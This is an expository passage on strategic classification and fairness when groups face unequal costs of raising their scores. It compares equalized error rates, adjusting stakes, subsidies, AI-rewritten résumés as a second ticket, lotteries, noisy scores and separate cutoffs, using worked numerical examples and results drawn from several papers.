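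Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a result of this kind in 2016, and Chouldechova proved another in 2017. As Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, summarize it, there are two exceptions: a classifier that makes no mistakes and groups with equal base rates. Researchers usually set both aside. Real classifiers make mistakes, and in a fixed population the institution has no control over base rates. (If the requirement covers only accepted people, as in the definition above, a false positive rate of zero is also enough.)

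Equal base rates allow both aims to be met together but guarantee neither. In the numerical example, half of each group is qualified. At a cutoff of 65, however, the true positive rate is 100% in A and 90% in B, and 91% of the people accepted from A are qualified, compared with 100% from B.

### Four criteria for a population that responds

Penn and Patty drop the assumption that base rates are fixed. As in earlier investment models, people qualify if their cost is no more than the stakes times the difference between the true and false positive rates.

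The model lets the institution choose the stakes separately for each group, which is one of its two additions. The other is negative costs, which describe people who would comply even if nobody checked. Their share of the group is its *sincere prevalence*. Penn and Patty speak of compliance because they have in mind matters such as taxes, regulation and eligibility for benefits, where people can still decide how to behave after learning the rule. The model doesn't fit a criminal record or a medical diagnosis, which people can no longer change.

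They then define four criteria.

| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Error-rate balance | both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate |
| Predictive parity | accepted people are equally likely to be qualified in both groups |
| Equal stakes | a positive decision, compared with a negative one, is worth the same in both groups |
| Aligned incentives | compliance in each group is at least as high as its sincere prevalence |

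Error-rate balance is another name for equalized odds. Equal stakes excludes policies under which the same decision has different consequences for different people, such as fines that rise with income. Aligned incentives is a weak requirement. It forbids an institution from discouraging compliance outright, but allows it to weaken an incentive that was working well.

### Equalizing the error rates, then the base rates

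Penn and Patty prove that an institution can satisfy error-rate balance, predictive parity and aligned incentives together, regardless of the groups' costs or how noisy their scores are. They prove this by constructing a policy that meets all three aims.

The institution first equalizes the error rates. In the court example, the bell curves have a standard deviation of 10 in group A and 20 in group B, so a cutoff of 60 produces different error rates. To remove the difference, the institution makes its decisions partly random, accepting people above 60 with one probability and people below 60 with a lower one. It chooses these two probabilities separately for each group to bring both error rates to a common target.

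| Rule | Chance of acceptance above 60 | Chance of acceptance below 60 | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cutoff, A | 100% | 0% | 84% | 16% |
| Plain cutoff, B | 100% | 0% | 69% | 31% |
| Penn and Patty's construction, A | 84% | 44% | 78% | 50% |
| Penn and Patty's construction, B | 100% | 28% | 78% | 50% |
| Randomizing only in A, to match B | 78% | 22% | 69% | 31% |

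The construction fixes the false positive rate at 50% and sets the true positive rate as high as both groups' scores allow. This reduces how much complying raises the chance of acceptance, from 68 percentage points in A and 38 in B to 28 in both. If half of each group complies, accuracy falls from 84% in A and 69% in B to 64% in both. Penn and Patty chose the construction to keep the proof simple and don't recommend using it. The last row of the table shows a less wasteful method, which leaves B's rule alone and adds just enough randomness to A's decisions to match it. Even then, 31% of A's compliant members are rejected, up from 16%, because the institution measures B badly.

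The lender can also equalize the base rates by adjusting the stakes, meaning how much a loan is worth to the borrower, for example by lowering the interest rate. In the earlier example, the lender accepts 80% of people who invest and 30% of those who don't. The cost of investing ranges from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 2 in group B. With stakes of 1 in A and 2 in B, half of each group invests, and 73% of accepted people repay in both. If investing raised the chance of acceptance by only 28 percentage points, as in the construction above, the lender would need stakes of about 1.8 and 3.6 to achieve the same investment rates.

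Unequal stakes more than offset B's higher costs. With stakes of 1 for A and 2 for B, the average member gains 0.425 after costs in A and 0.85 in B. People who never invest also do twice as well in B, because some of them get the more valuable loan by mistake. Members of A could reasonably object if B's costs are higher because its members face higher prices. The objection fails if B's costs only look twice as high because a loan was worth half as much to its members. In that case, doubling the stakes makes a loan worth the same to both groups and leaves no difference between them.

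The criteria also don't specify how high compliance should be. Stakes of 0.5 in A and 1 in B would satisfy the same three criteria, with only a quarter of each group investing. In the proof, the stakes are zero for the group with the higher sincere prevalence, so its members gain nothing from a positive decision. Penn and Patty add that any positive stakes for this group would also work if the other group's stakes rose accordingly.

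### When equal stakes are possible

If the stakes and error rates are the same for everyone, people in both groups comply up to the same cost. Predictive parity then requires both groups to have the same share of members at or below that cost. If B has a smaller share than A at every cost (B's costs *stochastically dominate* A's), this is impossible and the stakes have to differ.

If the two cost distributions cross at a cost of zero or more, the institution can set equal stakes so that people comply when their cost is no higher than that, and all four criteria hold. If the distributions cross only at a negative cost, the equal stakes would have to be negative, which means a positive decision would leave people worse off.

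Penn and Patty illustrate the three cases with costs that follow bell curves. In the table, A is always the group with the higher sincere prevalence, and E is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

| Case | Costs in A (mean, standard deviation) | Costs in B | Sincere prevalence, A and B | Stakes | Compliance in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's costs are higher throughout | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 50% and 16% | 0 in A, 1/E in B | 50% |
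| The distributions cross at 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 50% and 16% | 2/E in both | 84% |
| The distributions cross at −2 | −1, 1 | 0, 2 | 84% and 50% | −2/E in both | 16% |

When B's costs are higher throughout, the unequal stakes raise compliance in B from 16% to 50% and leave compliance in A unchanged. Stakes of 1/E in A and 2/E in B would bring both groups to 84%. Equal stakes can come close to equality here but can't achieve it exactly. With stakes of 3/E for everyone, 99.9% of A and 97.7% of B would comply. If the error rates were 80% and 30%, more than 99% of accepted people in each group would then be qualified. Expense is the obstacle to this solution, and the model leaves it out.

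In the case where the cost distributions cross at 2, B has fewer members who find compliance easy, but A has more with very high costs. With stakes of 2/E, everyone complies except the 16% of each group whose costs are above 2. A would comply at a higher rate than B if the stakes were lower, and at a lower rate if they were higher. Penn and Patty stress that this case is robust, because a small change in either distribution moves the crossing without removing it. But an institution still has to know where the crossing is and set the stakes to match.

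In the last case, compliance falls from 84% to 16% in A and from 50% to 16% in B, because a commitment to equal stakes forces the institution to penalize the behavior it wants. Without that commitment, it could leave A's stakes at zero and set B's at 2/E, and 84% of each group would comply.

A useful crossing is unlikely when every change costs B at least as much as it costs A, as in Hu et al. and Milli et al. If the groups are otherwise alike, B can't have a larger share of members below any positive cost. The two distributions can still meet at the extremes. In the lender example, they meet at a cost of zero, where the stakes are zero and nobody invests, and at a cost of 2, the highest in B, where equal stakes of 4 would persuade everyone in both groups to invest. All four criteria hold at both extremes, but a lender is unlikely to want the first or be able to afford the second.

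### Changing what the employer rewards

Somerstep and colleagues try to satisfy the conflicting criteria while paying both groups the same wage. In their model, workers gradually enter and leave a labor market, and new workers decide how much to train after seeing the current hiring rule. The employer wants a rule that eventually settles the workforce into a state where both groups are equally productive and have equal acceptance rates, error rates and predictive values.

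No useful rule can equalize both error rates and training rates if the employer has only one test and sets one cutoff for each group. The test works the same way for everyone, so equal error rates require a common cutoff, and under a common cutoff the higher-cost group trains less. Somerstep and colleagues apply this reasoning to Coate and Loury's model and show that if group B's costs are higher throughout and have no upper limit, the criteria can be met together only when nobody in either group is qualified. This agrees with Penn and Patty's result for equal stakes.

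Fairness aims are easier to meet together when the employer can reward several skills and weight them differently for each group. Suppose productivity depends equally on two skills that workers can train and two traits they can't change, all four independent and equally varied in both groups. Raising a skill by x costs ½x² in A and x² in B, so a worker's effort on a skill is again its weight divided by the group's cost parameter, 1 in A and 2 in B. The weights below are invented, but they satisfy the conditions in the paper's proof.

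| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the two skills | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Weights on the two fixed traits | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Training | 1 unit of one skill | half a unit of each skill |
| Average gain in score | 1 | 1 |
| Average gain in productivity | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of training | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Members of B overcome their higher costs by dividing their effort between two skills, because the first half unit of each skill is cheap. Each group's score contains three equally informative features, so the scores are equally accurate. If the groups started out alike, they end up with the same productivity, acceptance rates, error rates and spending on training.

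Somerstep and colleagues prove that such rules exist when there are enough skills and enough fixed traits. The theorem covers groups that differ either in costs or in initial skills. In a simulation where groups differed in both, a rule found by computer search almost eliminated the gaps among the workers used to find it, but left somewhat larger gaps among new workers. The employer also has to know how workers would respond to any rule it might choose.

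Somerstep and colleagues' solution makes the employer's scores less accurate than they could be, because the employer ignores a useful skill in A and a useful trait in B. Two applicants with identical records can also get different scores if they belong to different groups. The paper calls its goal "equality of treatment", but this means equal rates across groups, not the same rule for everyone.

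Penn and Patty contrast their approach, which assumes that some inequalities persist, with that of Somerstep and colleagues, which they say relies on the population changing until the groups respond alike. The contrast is weaker when the groups differ in costs. In the example, a point of skill always costs B twice as much, and only the difference in productivity disappears. That difference would return if the employer went back to a common rule.

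### What equal desirable effort costs in accuracy

The two groups in this example are equally productive, but A trains one skill by a full unit, while B trains both by half a unit. The measure of unfairness that Efthymiou and colleagues use adds up the differences in effort on each skill. If both skills have a desirability of 1, the total is 1, and an institution with a tolerance below 1 could not use these weights.

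Efthymiou and colleagues ask how much accuracy an institution loses by keeping this total within its tolerance when it uses one set of weights for everyone. They measure the loss as the squared distance between the institution's weights and the true weights, so a loss of 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of decisions become wrong.

In the earlier example, the score uses a single desirable feature, and the cost parameter is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. When the feature has a weight of w in the score, the groups' efforts differ by w/2, so a tolerance of β limits the weight to 2β. If the feature's true weight is 1, the loss is (1 − 2β)² for tolerances up to 0.5.

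| Tolerance | Largest weight allowed | Effort in A | Effort in B | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Reducing the gap by a fifth causes a loss of only 0.04, while closing the last fifth adds a loss of 0.36. The institution can achieve full equality only by ignoring the feature, so nobody makes any effort.

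In general the loss is harder to calculate, so Efthymiou and colleagues prove upper bounds on it. For a measure like the one above and a strict enough tolerance, the bound is the amount by which the most accurate rule exceeds the tolerance, multiplied by a constant and then squared. The constant reflects the groups' costs, what they know about the rule and which features are desirable. In the single-feature example, the excess is 0.5 − β and the constant is 2, so the bound equals the actual loss. Another bound covers a much wider range of fairness measures but is far less useful. If the true weights have a total length of at most 1, this bound is 4 at any tolerance, which is the loss from using weights exactly opposite to the true ones.

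The loss from equalizing desirable effort also depends on which features predict the outcome. Suppose there are two features, each still twice as costly for B, and only the first is desirable. If the true weights are 0.6 on the desirable feature and 0.8 on the other, full equality of desirable effort leads to a loss of 0.36. If the weights are swapped, the loss is 0.64. There would be no loss if both groups had the same costs and knew the same amount about the rule, because their efforts would already be equal.

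The researchers tested this on the Adult data, American census records that are often used to predict income. They used eight features and treated education, occupation and class of work as desirable. They divided people in three ways: at age 35, by whether they came from a Western country, and by whether they had finished high school. For each division, they ran the calculation with equal costs and then with one group's costs doubled.

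Efthymiou and colleagues found that fairness reduced accuracy most when they divided people by education. With that division, accuracy was lowest at the strictest tolerance and recovered most slowly as the tolerance increased. Doubling one group's costs also caused substantial losses of accuracy for the divisions by age and country, but only at the strictest tolerances. With the division by education, the losses persisted at looser tolerances than they had with equal costs. The researchers conclude that fairness reduces accuracy most when the groups differ in the features the regulator wants people to improve. This result is partly built into the test, because education both defined the groups and counted as a desirable feature. They also assumed the costs and the strength of the causal links between features.

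A second experiment used data on credit-card customers in Taiwan, with payment history, bill payments and education as the desirable features. The researchers divided customers by age, education and marital status. This time accuracy recovered fairly quickly for all three divisions, even when one group's costs were twice the other's.

The division by age shows that a close link between group differences and desirable features doesn't alone determine how quickly the institution can recover accuracy. People in this model learn the rule from their own group, so they understand only how it treats the main ways in which that group's members vary. On a scale where 1 means that both groups can learn about the same things, the overlap was 0.93 for younger and older customers and about 0.80 for the other two divisions. What the age groups could learn about was the most closely tied to the desirable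 features, but the institution could still recover accuracy quickly, probably because it could rely on features that both groups understood.

In the Taiwanese data, the accuracy bounds that use details of the groups came close to the actual losses as the tolerance increased. The more general bounds on social welfare, which the paper defines as people's average true quality after they respond, hardly changed with the tolerance, even where the actual loss fell quickly. An institution could therefore use the detailed accuracy bounds to choose a tolerance if it had good estimates of each group's costs.

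## Do subsidies, second attempts or random decisions help the higher-cost group?

In the numerical example, a point costs group B's members twice as much as it costs the other group, so the obvious remedy is to subsidize half of B's cost. Penn and Patty raised the stakes for one group, whereas a subsidy lowers the cost and leaves the stakes unchanged. Hu and colleagues proved that an institution that subsidizes B may also raise its cutoff, and that both groups can end up worse off.

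### When a subsidy raises the cutoff

At a cutoff of 60, the only people misclassified are members of A who start between 40 and 50, but without a subsidy, a higher cutoff would exclude qualified members of B. If the institution pays half of B's costs, a point costs 0.05 in both groups and everyone can gain up to 20 points, so a cutoff of 70 produces no errors.

No applicant gains from this change. Members of A who start between 40 and 50 lose their places, and those who start between 50 and 70 pay more than before. A member of B who starts at 55 used to pay 0.50 for five points and now pays 0.75 for fifteen. One who starts at 60 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.50. A member of B who starts at exactly 50 pays the same as before.

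The table compares this subsidy with alternatives. A group's payoff is the value of acceptance minus what a person spends, averaged over all members of the group. The groups are equally large.

| Arrangement | Cutoff | Average payoff, A | Average payoff, B | Errors, both groups together | Subsidy per member of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 5% | none |
| No subsidy | 70 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 5% | none |
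| Half of B's costs paid | 70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | none | 0.10 |
| Half of B's costs paid | 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% | 0.10 |
| First 1.00 of B's costs paid | 70 | 0.40 | 0.45 | none | 0.15 |
| Nobody can change a score | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none | none |

Going from the first row to the third closes the social gap and equalizes both error rates, so the result satisfies equalized odds. But the burden on qualified members rises from 0.10 to 0.20 in B and from 0.05 to 0.20 in A. An auditor who looked only at differences between the groups would report an improvement.

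In Hu and colleagues' example, two equally large groups, A and B, have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Raising a score from zero to x costs 8√x + x in A and 12√x in B. Members of A are qualified from 0.4 and members of B from 0.3. Without a subsidy, the institution chooses a cutoff of about 0.398, which classifies B perfectly but accepts unqualified members of A who start between 0.272 and 0.4. When it can offer a subsidy, it has B's members pay 55.8% of their costs and raises the cutoff to about 0.546, which classifies A perfectly but rejects qualified members of B who start between 0.3 and 0.348. Members of B who still get in pay more despite the subsidy. For someone who starts at 0.36, the cost rises from 0.37 to 0.93.

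The harm comes from the higher cutoff, so it depends on the original cutoff. If the institution in the numerical example had already chosen 70, the same subsidy would let in the qualified members of B who start between 50 and 60, halve the costs of those who start between 60 and 70, and leave A unaffected. The institution in Hu and colleagues' example starts from a low cutoff, as expected when costs are concave. They also found cases where a subsidy harms both groups when each point costs the same, and even when the institution counts a false rejection as twice as bad as a false acceptance.

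A flat subsidy, which covers each person's costs up to a fixed amount, can do less damage. If the institution pays the first 1.00 of B's costs and raises the threshold to 70, every member of B pays what she paid at 60 without a subsidy. Only A loses, but the institution spends 50% more than it would on the proportional subsidy. Hu and colleagues prove a weaker result for flat subsidies than for proportional ones. Some individuals may gain, but in some cases the average payoff falls in both groups.

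They recommend that an institution that wants to help B keep classifying people the same way after introducing the subsidy. In the table, holding the cutoff at 60 raises B's average payoff from 0.45 to 0.50 without lowering A's. But the institution then accepts unqualified members of B who start between 40 and 50, so its errors double, and it also pays for the subsidy. An institution that cares only about accuracy would not do this voluntarily. It would readily agree if its cutoff were already 70, because the subsidy would then remove errors without any change in the standard.

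Hu and colleagues also show that, for some cost functions, the institution and both groups would prefer that nobody could change their features. The last row of the table comes close to this. In that row, each group's average payoff is at least as high as under any other arrangement, and the institution makes no errors.

### Paying for real improvement

An institution has less reason to raise its cutoff if the subsidy makes people qualified. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) model an institution that publishes a classifier and an incentive scheme together before anyone responds. The scheme, which the institution or another body can run, is meant to make genuine effort more attractive than cheating. Jin and colleagues study how this can raise people's overall skills and narrow differences between groups in acceptance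 rates or true positive rates.

Suppose applicants in the numerical example could also study, at a cost of 0.08 a point in A and 0.16 in B, and that studying improves their qualifications as well as their scores. Without a subsidy, they all prefer gaming, which costs 0.05 a point in A and 0.10 in B. If the institution pays half the cost of studying in both groups, studying costs applicants 0.04 and 0.08 a point, less than gaming. The institution can then lower the cutoff to 50, because everyone who reaches it is qualified, and applicants who were already qualified no longer bear any cost. It accepts 75% of A and 62.5% of B, compared with 60% and 50% without the subsidy, when the cutoff is 60.

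Both groups gain, but A gains more, and the difference in acceptance rates grows from 10 to 12.5 percentage points. To remove this difference, the institution would have to pay three quarters of group B's cost of studying, which would raise its spending per member of B from 0.06 to 0.375. It would also have to subsidize only studying, which is hard when it can't tell from an invoice whether a tutor taught algebra or guessing tricks. Even a well-aimed subsidy can have side effects on other groups, as Liu and colleagues found in their credit simulations.

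### A second ticket for every applicant

Job applicants can now have an AI tool rewrite a résumé in seconds, so gaming the selection process takes almost no effort or money. But some applicants have better tools than others, which has much the same effect as a difference in cost. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the employer run every submitted résumé through its own AI tool, score both versions and count the higher score. The employer doesn't need to know which tool an applicant used or which group they belong to.

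In the model, a résumé contains style and fundamentals, such as experience and programming skills. A tool leaves the fundamentals alone and replaces the style with a random draw whose quality depends on the tool. Group A's tool tends to produce better style than group B's. Applicants submit whichever version scores higher, the original or the rewrite. The employer wants the highest true positive rate possible with no false positives.

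An applicant whose original résumé scores below the cutoff misses out only if both rewrites also fall short:

chance of rejection = (chance that her own tool's version falls short) × (chance that the employer's version falls short).

The second factor is the same for everyone, so it shrinks the difference between the groups. Suppose A's tool gets a given résumé to the cutoff 60% of the time, B's tool 20% and the employer's tool 50%. With one ticket, the chance of acceptance is 60% for A and 20% for B. With two, it is 80% for A and 60% for B, so the gap falls from 40 percentage points to 20.

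Cohen and colleagues prove that the second ticket never widens the gap for any résumé and never lowers either group's true positive rate, as long as the best cutoff stays the same. Hu and colleagues recommend a fixed cutoff as a safeguard for subsidies, but here the cutoff can stay fixed without any self-restraint by the employer. If the employer's tool is no better than A's, the old cutoff already keeps out any unqualified person whom the tool could help, so the employer has no reason to raise it. A stronger tool might lift unqualified applicants over the cutoff, which could give the employer a reason to raise it.

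More rewrites by the employer would shrink the gap further. In the example, it would fall to 10 points after the second and 5 after the third. Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap eventually disappears if the employer's tool is at least as good as A's. This assumption and the earlier one both hold only if the two tools are equally good. The researchers also observed that a second rewrite by the same tool changes a résumé much less than the first, so extra rounds would help less than the formula implies. But the employer's first rewrite may help B more than the formula implies, because A's members have already had most of the benefit.

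They tested the scheme on 520 real résumés, half from designers and half from project managers, using an open-source program that compares the words in a résumé with those in a job description. They assigned the résumés to the two groups at random. Group A and the employer used OpenAI's GPT-4o, while group B had a weaker tool or none.

| B's tool | Job | True positive rate, one ticket | True positive rate, two tickets | Size of gap, one ticket | Size of gap, two tickets |
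|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | manager | 11% | 14% | 10 points | 5 points |
| None | designer | 22% | 38% | 27 points | 1 point |
| GPT-3.5 | manager | 9% | 11% | 9 points | 8 points |
| GPT-3.5 | designer | 26% | 30% | 15 points | 8 points |
| GPT-4o mini | manager | 12% | 13% | 4 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o mini | designer | 33% | 36% | 0 points | 1 point |

The scheme helped most when B had no tool. For the manager's job, the first row implies that the employer accepted about 6% of B's qualified applicants with one ticket and about 12% with two, while the rate for A's stayed at about 16%. The employer still rejected most qualified applicants because it was trying to avoid false positives.

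The last two rows suggest that a good free tool has most of the same effect. GPT-4o mini was free when Cohen and colleagues wrote, and with it B had almost caught up before the employer did anything. The size of the problem therefore depends on how much better paid tools are than free ones at the time, and the models tested are now old. The experiment also provides little evidence about who would do the job well, since "qualified" meant only that the résumé came from someone in the right occupation.

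The scheme works because the employer can make the second attempt itself. A college can offer applicants a free retake of an exam, as Tennessee did, but the student has to sit it herself.

### Random decisions

A second attempt gives members of group B some of the advantage that members of group A already have. Random decisions can instead remove the incentive to game the classifier. With a fixed cutoff, one more point can turn a rejection into an acceptance, which is worth a large expense. If each point only raises the chance of acceptance by an amount worth less than the point costs, nobody has a reason to buy any.

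Braverman and Garg give an example in which random decisions improve accuracy. Half the people have a feature value of 1 and are unqualified, and half have a value of 2 and are qualified. Moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. No fixed rule gets more than half its decisions right, because if the institution accepts only people at 2, everyone at 1 moves there. If it instead accepts everyone at 2 and a random half of the people at 1, moving would raise an unqualified person's chance of acceptance by 0.5, which only equals the cost, so she stays. The institution then decides correctly about all the qualified people and half the unqualified ones, or 75% of the population.

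They measure a rule's *efficiency* by its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming. For a broad class of costs, they prove that some rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to change their features. The proof starts from any rule f, where f(y) is the chance of acceptance at y, and replaces it with

g(x) = the highest value of f(y) − c(x, y) over all y.

Each person's new chance of acceptance equals the best net payoff she could have had by moving under the old rule.

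With a cutoff of 60 and group A's costs, this gives a lottery in which the chance of acceptance is zero up to a score of 40, then rises by 5 percentage points with each further point, reaching 100% at 60. Raising a score by one point costs at least 0.05 in both groups, so nobody games the score.

| Starting score | Payoff in A, cutoff 60 | Payoff in B, cutoff 60 | Payoff in either group, lottery |
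|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 55 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On average, the lottery leaves A's members exactly as well off as the cutoff did and makes many of B's better off. It wrongly accepts 2.5% of each group and wrongly rejects another 2.5%, so overall accuracy is 95%, the same as with any fixed cutoff from 60 to 70. But because unequal costs no longer affect anyone's chances, both groups now have a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%.

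In this example, the lottery is more accurate than any fixed cutoff if a point costs B more than twice what it costs A. At four times the cost, the best fixed cutoffs misclassify 7.5% of applicants, while the lottery still misclassifies 5%. But the lottery's accuracy depends on how much a point costs A. If it cost A 0.025, the chance of acceptance would have to rise across a range of 40 points instead of 20, and the lottery would misclassify 10%.

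A bigger drawback of random decisions may be that the public is less willing to accept them. A qualified applicant with a score of 50 has only an even chance of being accepted, and one with a score of 55 is rejected a quarter of the time. Some people would rather pay 0.25 for a certain place than take that risk, even though the average payoff is the same. Braverman and Garg also note that the law may require identical decisions for applicants with identical features.

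The institution also has to stick to the random rule it announced. Once nobody games, it sees everyone's original score and could avoid all mistakes by quietly accepting everyone who scores 50 or more. Applicants who expected this would start gaming again. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule more accurate than the best fixed one gives the institution this incentive to break its commitment.

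Separate lotteries at several institutions would make gaming worthwhile again. Suppose an applicant with a score of 40 has no chance at either of two colleges. If she spends 0.25 to reach 45, she has a 25% chance at each and about a 44% chance of getting into at least one. The colleges would have to coordinate to prevent this.

### Noisy scores

An institution can get a similar effect from a noisy score and a fixed cutoff. An exam mark depends partly on luck, such as how well a student slept. Cramming can raise her expected mark, but it can't control the luck. If luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, one more expected point raises her chance of passing by at most about 0.4/σ. In the numerical example, that increase is at most 0.05 if σ is at least 8, so with that much noise and a cutoff of 50, nobody games the score. The institution then misclassifies about 6.4% of each group,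 slightly more than with the lottery.

Braverman and Garg prefer noise to lotteries because an institution that never receives the precise information can't go back on its promise to ignore it. They prove that enough noise equalizes accuracy between groups that differ only in costs. They also give an example in which noise raises overall accuracy, where a point costs one group ten times as much as the other.

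However, noise protects B only if each applicant is tested once. If students can pay to retake the exam, as in the model by Ling and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 8 gives those who sit it twice about 4.5 extra points on average. That could restore the advantage that the noise removed.

### Random cutoffs

The timing of the draw matters as well. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* proposes drawing the cutoff at random so that similar people get similar treatment on average, but in its model people see the drawn cutoff before they respond, so they still game it and the errors still fall in the same direction. If every cutoff from 60 to 70 were equally likely, a member of B who starts at 55 would get in half the time and one who starts at 56 would get in 60% of the time, a smaller difference than that between certain rejection and certain acceptance. But on average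 the institution would still wrongly accept 5% of A and wrongly reject 5% of B, the same as with a fixed cutoff of 65.

The paper's experiments also give no reason to expect help for the disadvantaged group. Their measure of accuracy is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the true positive rate with the share of accepted people who are qualified. On simulated applicants based on American credit scores, the strictest version of the method cut the largest ratio of the difference in two people's treatment to the distance between them from 4.4 to 0.1, while the F1 score fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On the records of 18,692 law students, even the mildest version lowered the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.587 and widened the gap in true positive rates between racial groups from 35 to 43 percentage points. The strictest version narrowed the gap to 31 points, with an F1 score of 0.545.

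The method needs an additional constraint, with a separate distribution of cutoffs for each group, to narrow gaps between groups reliably. On the credit data, limiting the gap in acceptance rates to about 11 points gave an F1 score of 0.818, compared with 0.857 for fixed cutoffs with a similar gap. Limiting it to 5 points lowered the score to 0.756. These experiments gave everyone the same response costs, so they don't test how random cutoffs would work when one group faces higher costs.

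### Dropping a costly feature

One way to add noise is to withhold information from the institution, most simply by no longer asking applicants for a feature. Frankel and Kartik advise relying less on data that people can manipulate, in order to improve accuracy. An institution concerned about applicants would instead drop features that are costly for them and add little accuracy. Milli and colleagues give such features as one case where the most accurate rule may not be the right choice.

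Suppose a college requires a certificate that costs each applicant in group A 0.10 units and each applicant in group B 0.40, where one unit is the value of a place. The college misclassifies 5% of applicants with the certificate and 7% without it. If each group has 100 applicants, half of them qualified, dropping the certificate causes four more errors in total. It also saves the qualified applicants 5 units in A and 20 in B, and removes the 0.30 difference in burden between the groups. On these figures, dropping it is worthwhile unless an error is more than about six times as bad as losing one unit.

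This remedy requires no subsidy, no lottery and no knowledge of who belongs to which group, but the college has to know how much the certificate costs people and how much accuracy it adds. The college should also check who bears the four extra errors. If those people are mostly qualified members of B with poor school grades, who could stand out only through the certificate, they suffer a serious loss despite the average saving.

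Applicants may also move their spending elsewhere, as American families did when colleges made admissions tests optional. If essay coaching then cost a typical qualified applicant 0.10 in group A and 0.50 in group B, the cost gap would be 0.40, larger than the one the college had removed.

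## Should each group have its own cutoff, and would that be lawful?

In the numerical example, group A can gain 20 points and group B only 10, so no common cutoff classifies everyone correctly. An institution that knows each applicant's group could give each group its own cutoff. Only the required score would then differ between groups, unlike in Penn and Patty's policy, which varied what a positive decision was worth to each group.

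### Two cutoffs in the numerical example

Cutoffs of 70 for A and 60 for B classify everyone correctly, but they reverse the gap in burden, which is then 0.20 in A and 0.10 in B. Members of A can raise their scores more easily, so the institution has to set a higher cutoff for them to keep unqualified people out.

Equal burdens require a different pair of cutoffs. At any cutoff t, B's burden is 0.001 × (t − 50)² and A's is half that. The burdens are equal when B's cutoff is about 71% as far above 50 as A's.

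| Rule | Cutoffs, A and B | Errors in A | Errors in B | Burden, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cutoff | 60 and 60 | 10% wrongly accepted | none | 0.05 and 0.10 |
| Common cutoff | 70 and 70 | none | 10% wrongly rejected | 0.20 and 0.40 |
| Most accurate | 70 and 60 | none | none | 0.20 and 0.10 |
| Equal burdens, A stays at 70 | 70 and 64.1 | none | 4.1% wrongly rejected | 0.20 and 0.20 |
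| Equal burdens, B stays at 60 | 64.1 and 60 | 5.9% wrongly accepted | none | 0.10 and 0.10 |

The only pair of cutoffs that classifies everyone correctly, 70 and 60, burdens the groups unequally. But both equal-burden rules produce fewer mistakes than any common cutoff.

Whether separate cutoffs help B depends on the rule they replace. If the common cutoff was 70, B's qualified members gain places or save money, and nothing changes for A. If it was 60, the institution becomes more accurate, but nothing changes for B. Some of A's members lose places they weren't qualified for, and others pay more for the places they keep.

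### Separate cutoffs for poorer neighborhoods

In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) estimated the effects of separate cutoffs in lending. They grouped borrowers by neighborhood income. A neighborhood counted as low- and moderate-income if its median income was less than 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area, or for the state if it was outside a metropolitan area.

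They used credit bureau records from 2000 to 2021 for a random 1% of a panel that covers 5% of Americans with a credit file. They trained a regression and a more flexible machine-learning model to predict which borrowers would avoid falling 90 days behind on any account over the next two years. Neither model used the borrower's location. The researchers then imagined a lender that sets one cutoff to maximize profit, assuming that it loses as much on one default as it earns on four repaid loans.

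In the most recent period, the machine-learning model's cutoff accepted 85% of creditworthy people in the poorer neighborhoods and 91% in the others. The researchers lowered the cutoff for the poorer neighborhoods until their rate was also about 91%, and kept the original cutoff for the others. This is statistical equal opportunity, with groups defined by neighborhood.

Across all test periods, the share of people in poorer neighborhoods who would get a loan and repay it rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who would get a loan and default rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. Defaulting also harms borrowers. The Philadelphia Fed's summary of the research, *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, mentions aggressive debt collection, court action and a lower credit score that makes later borrowing harder.

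Meursault and colleagues put the lender's loss at about 0.6% of profit, but this doesn't fit their other figures. A default loses four times as much as a repaid loan earns, so a 9.6-point rise in repaid loans would outweigh a 1.8-point rise in defaults, and profit would rise. A starting share of about 64% instead of 58.6% would fit both the 85% acceptance rate and the lost profit, but the gain in repaid loans would then be only about half as large as the paper reports.

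The researchers suggest that lenders introduce separate cutoffs when they upgrade their models. In their simulation, lenders earned more using the machine-learning model with separate cutoffs than using the regression with a single cutoff. That might make the change easier for a lender to accept, but the lender would still earn less than it could using the machine-learning model with a single cutoff.

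The study treats scores as fixed and does not model how people would respond to the new cutoffs. Its method closes a gap that arises because scores predict repayment less well in poorer neighborhoods, regardless of what a point costs there. The same method would change nothing in the numerical example, because any common cutoff already gives both groups equal true positive rates on the original records. To find the cutoffs of 70 and 60, the institution would need to know what a point costs in each group or observe who is accepted after people respond.

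### Practical objections and replies

An institution's estimate of costs can go out of date. Suppose a free online course halves the cost of a point for B, to 0.05, while the institution keeps its cutoffs at 70 and 60. Unqualified members of B who start between 40 and 50 then get in. The institution makes as many mistakes overall as it would with a common cutoff of 65, and all of them favor B.

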